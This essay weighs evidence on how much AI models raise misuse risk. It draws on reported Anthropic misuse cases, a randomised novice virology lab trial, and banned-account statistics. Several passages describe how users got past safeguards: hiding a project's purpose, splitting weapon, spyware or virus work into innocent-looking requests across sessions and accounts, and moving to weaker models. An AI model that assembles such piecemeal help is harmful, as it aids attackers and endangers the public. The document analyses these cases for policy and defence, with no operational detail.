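Lone actors have used models to plan mass shootings and bombings, according to Timm and colleagues. The number of victims in such an attack is a poor measure of uplift, because people carried out shootings and bombings long before chatbots existed. An investigator would have to compare the model's answers with what the attacker already knew or could have found by searching, then determine whether they changed the plan. Even that comparison could miss any encouragement the chatbot gave to a person who was still undecided.

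Anthropic caught a group in northern Yemen developing guided weapons. The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write the software that steers a rocket. The models seem to have gained this ability fairly recently. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier they would have been worse at improving software for a drone or missile, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*.

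Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group hid the purpose of the software and spread the work over many sessions so that none revealed the whole project. It then test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon.

This case clearly involved capability and bypass, and probably uplift, since the model did work that would otherwise have needed engineers. The attempt failed at the last step, at least on that occasion. But by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude, so the ban could not stop them from using it.

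### Help that needed no jailbreak

Some of the most worrying help came in response to requests that the safeguards allowed. A user drafted an entire grant application with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The project would identify genes that the virus uses to disable its host's immune defences and confirm that removing one of them weakens the virus in mice. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifiers did not block the work, which explicitly focused on weakening the virus, but Anthropic points out that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to evade the immune system.

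It is uncertain whether this was misuse. The user reached Claude through a reseller that hid its customers' identities, but Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm. It also withholds their names and countries, so outsiders can't investigate. The application described a laboratory with high-containment facilities, whose staff could presumably have written a proposal themselves. The model probably saved them time and perhaps improved the design. Altering a virus would also take much more work than writing a proposal.

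Another biological case shows how a safeguard can reduce uplift without stopping the user. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. All the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger models block such work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and worth much less than a stronger model's would have been. The company was assessing its own product, but its judgement is plausible, and it suggests that blocking such work on stronger models can help protect the public even if some users aren't caught.

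### A laboratory trial with novices

None of these cases has a comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that had one. Of the 153 participants, all with little laboratory experience, 76 could use only the internet and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

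Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how useful they were rather than how well their developers had safeguarded them.

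Four of the people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models having greatly reduced the chance of success, had no effect on it, or more than doubled it.

The range is so wide because the work was harder than almost anyone had expected:

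| | Core sequence completed, internet only | Core sequence completed, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 12.3 per cent, and the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting that increase. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance would require roughly 700 people.

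Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, although they estimated an 85.5 per cent chance of some benefit. They devised this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the test they had registered in advance.

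Gains on individual tasks could in principle compound. If models made each of the three core tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and success on one didn't affect the others, the whole sequence would be almost three times as likely to succeed. There is no sign of this in the same statistical model, which estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

Participants with models got further through the work than the internet group. They were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8 per cent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people took part in many of the steps and someone who failed early could not reach the later ones. Still, a novice who gets further before failing might succeed with more time.

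People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling a dish of cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a novice may not recognise such mistakes.

The trial used mid-2025 models because it ran from June to August 2025. Participants received new models as they came out, including GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The results appeared in February 2026. Trials like this take so long to run and analyse that the models will usually be out of date by the time the results are published.

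The study does not show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026, or with much more practice using models. Participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project, as a real attacker would.

Tests of written work have found larger effects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus, and those with models had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of producing a feasible version (interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean 54 per cent with a model. AISI also reports that novices in its laboratory studies could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success differs from what Hong and colleagues found for growing cells, but it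 may arise because keener participants both ask more questions and work harder.

Trials on computers can cover more subjects at lower cost. One such trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy to answer written questions, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds to do programming tasks. These trials can measure whether a model helps someone plan, but not whether that person can carry out the plan.

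### What developers claim for newer models

In June 2026, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The trial is not evidence for or against this claim, because its participants were novices. A well-resourced group already has trained staff and a laboratory, so the difficulties that stopped most of the novices might not stop it.

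Anthropic wrote in September that tests had clearly shown 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 to be well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It added that "the evidence is no longer certain" for current models. This claim is weaker than the one about Mythos 5, because it means only that Anthropic can no longer rule out such help.

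Outsiders would struggle to check either statement, because a direct test would mean giving skilled people an unrestricted model and a dangerous goal. Anthropic has some interest in making its models sound powerful, but the suspension of Fable 5 showed that a reputation for danger can also badly hurt its business.

### Whether existing tools would have been enough

Sceptics argue that developers should look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do. In its simplest form, the expected added harm is

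$$H = N\,(p_1 - p_0)\,S$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances of success with and without the model, and *S* is the harm from one success. A frightening conversation with a chatbot is not evidence that *p*₁ is much larger than *p*₀.

The difference may be small, partly because many people can get by with weaker models. Anthropic's own cases support this. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used ordinary Claude models to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. A China-based researcher building software to plan attacks on air defences ran a model on his own network alongside Claude. Blocking these users completely might have done little more than delay them.

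But attackers go to considerable trouble to reach the best models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all without success. The criminal would have had no reason to try if a free model had seemed just as good. Thefts of ordinary AI keys are weaker evidence, since a stolen key also provides free computing and a false identity. The bird flu case suggests that pushing a user towards a weaker model can matter. The lag between closed and open models also gives defenders time to prepare.

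Marginal risk also shares the weakness of other relative measures, since each release may seem to add little while the total risk rises.

### Harmless requests that add up

Blocking openly dangerous requests may achieve little if an attacker can assemble dangerous help from innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic investigated an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the user divided the work into ordinary programming jobs. GTG-1002 and the Yemeni group also divided their work this way.

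This approach requires some expertise, because a person has to know which pieces are necessary and how they fit together. That limits how much it helps a novice, although a second model could do some of the planning.

The pieces can also reveal a pattern. Suppose one user in a million is building spyware, and that each of ten requests is twice as likely to come from such a person as from anyone else. No single request would justify a ban. If the requests are independent, though, all ten together multiply the odds by

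$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

and raise the suspicion to about one in a thousand, which is enough to justify a closer look. If the user spreads the requests over five accounts, each account shows only two of them, and the suspicion rises only to about one in 250,000. The Iranian user worked through 16 separate organisations, each with a single member. Monitoring can therefore answer part of this objection, but only if the developer can tell which accounts belong together.

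### Physical skill

The laboratory trial is sceptics' best evidence that the difficulty of practical work still protects the public from biological weapons. About 95 per cent of novices failed to complete the core sequence, even with models that had no safety classifiers. The failed rocket test in Yemen also suggests that practical work remains an obstacle to building weapons.

However, the trial did not find that manual skill was the main obstacle. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models' mistakes in that task were partly intellectual. A better model could correct those mistakes even if users' manual skills did not improve. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models could retrieve the right sequences but still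 struggled to assemble them in the correct order, a gap that later models might close.

The need for hands-on skill also offers no protection against cyberattacks, and little against a state laboratory whose staff already have that skill. The users in the orthopoxvirus and bird flu cases were working scientists.

### What banned accounts can reveal

Developers publish reports only on the misuse they detect, and usually on the most striking cases. Anthropic warns that its examples are not typical misuse. Someone who reads only these reports could easily overestimate how much damage models do.

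The same difficulty affects statistics about misuse. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the period to 56.1 per cent in the second. They concluded that AI was helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

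Better detection could account for the whole increase. For every 100 low-risk accounts in the sample, there were about 50 riskier ones in the first half and 128 in the second. The same change would appear if attackers behaved as before but Anthropic became about 2.5 times better at catching the riskier accounts and no better at catching the rest. The 832 accounts were also the ones with enough detail to analyse, not a random sample of all the accounts Anthropic banned.

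The risk score also doesn't measure uplift. It gives up to 35 points for the attacker's intent and skill, up to 35 for the model's capacity to help and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. An account could score highly even if the attacker would have done as much damage without AI. The data are more useful for showing what attackers ask for. Attackers used 69 per cent of the accounts to seek Claude's help with developing tools such as malware, but only 6.5 per cent to move between computers inside a victim's network.

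But the sample may also leave out the worst misuse. Careful attackers and people who run open-weight models at home are less likely to appear in it. Anthropic suspects that people who state a malicious purpose are often less sophisticated. Detected cases could therefore overstate how common serious misuse is and understate how much models help the most capable attackers.

### Harm too rare to count

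Incident counts also might not show a growing risk of catastrophe. Suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack from 1 to 2 per cent. If the years are independent, the chance of three years without an attack would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent, so three years without one would be very weak evidence that the risk hadn't doubled. Yet if such an attack killed 100,000 people, the extra percentage point would add an average of 1,000 deaths a year.

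Fraud and data theft, by contrast, happen often enough that a large increase would show up in the figures, so a sceptic can reasonably ask where the additional victims are. For a pandemic, the absence of victims so far is weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger either. It is also consistent with AI having raised the yearly chance of a pandemic by a hundredth of a percentage point.
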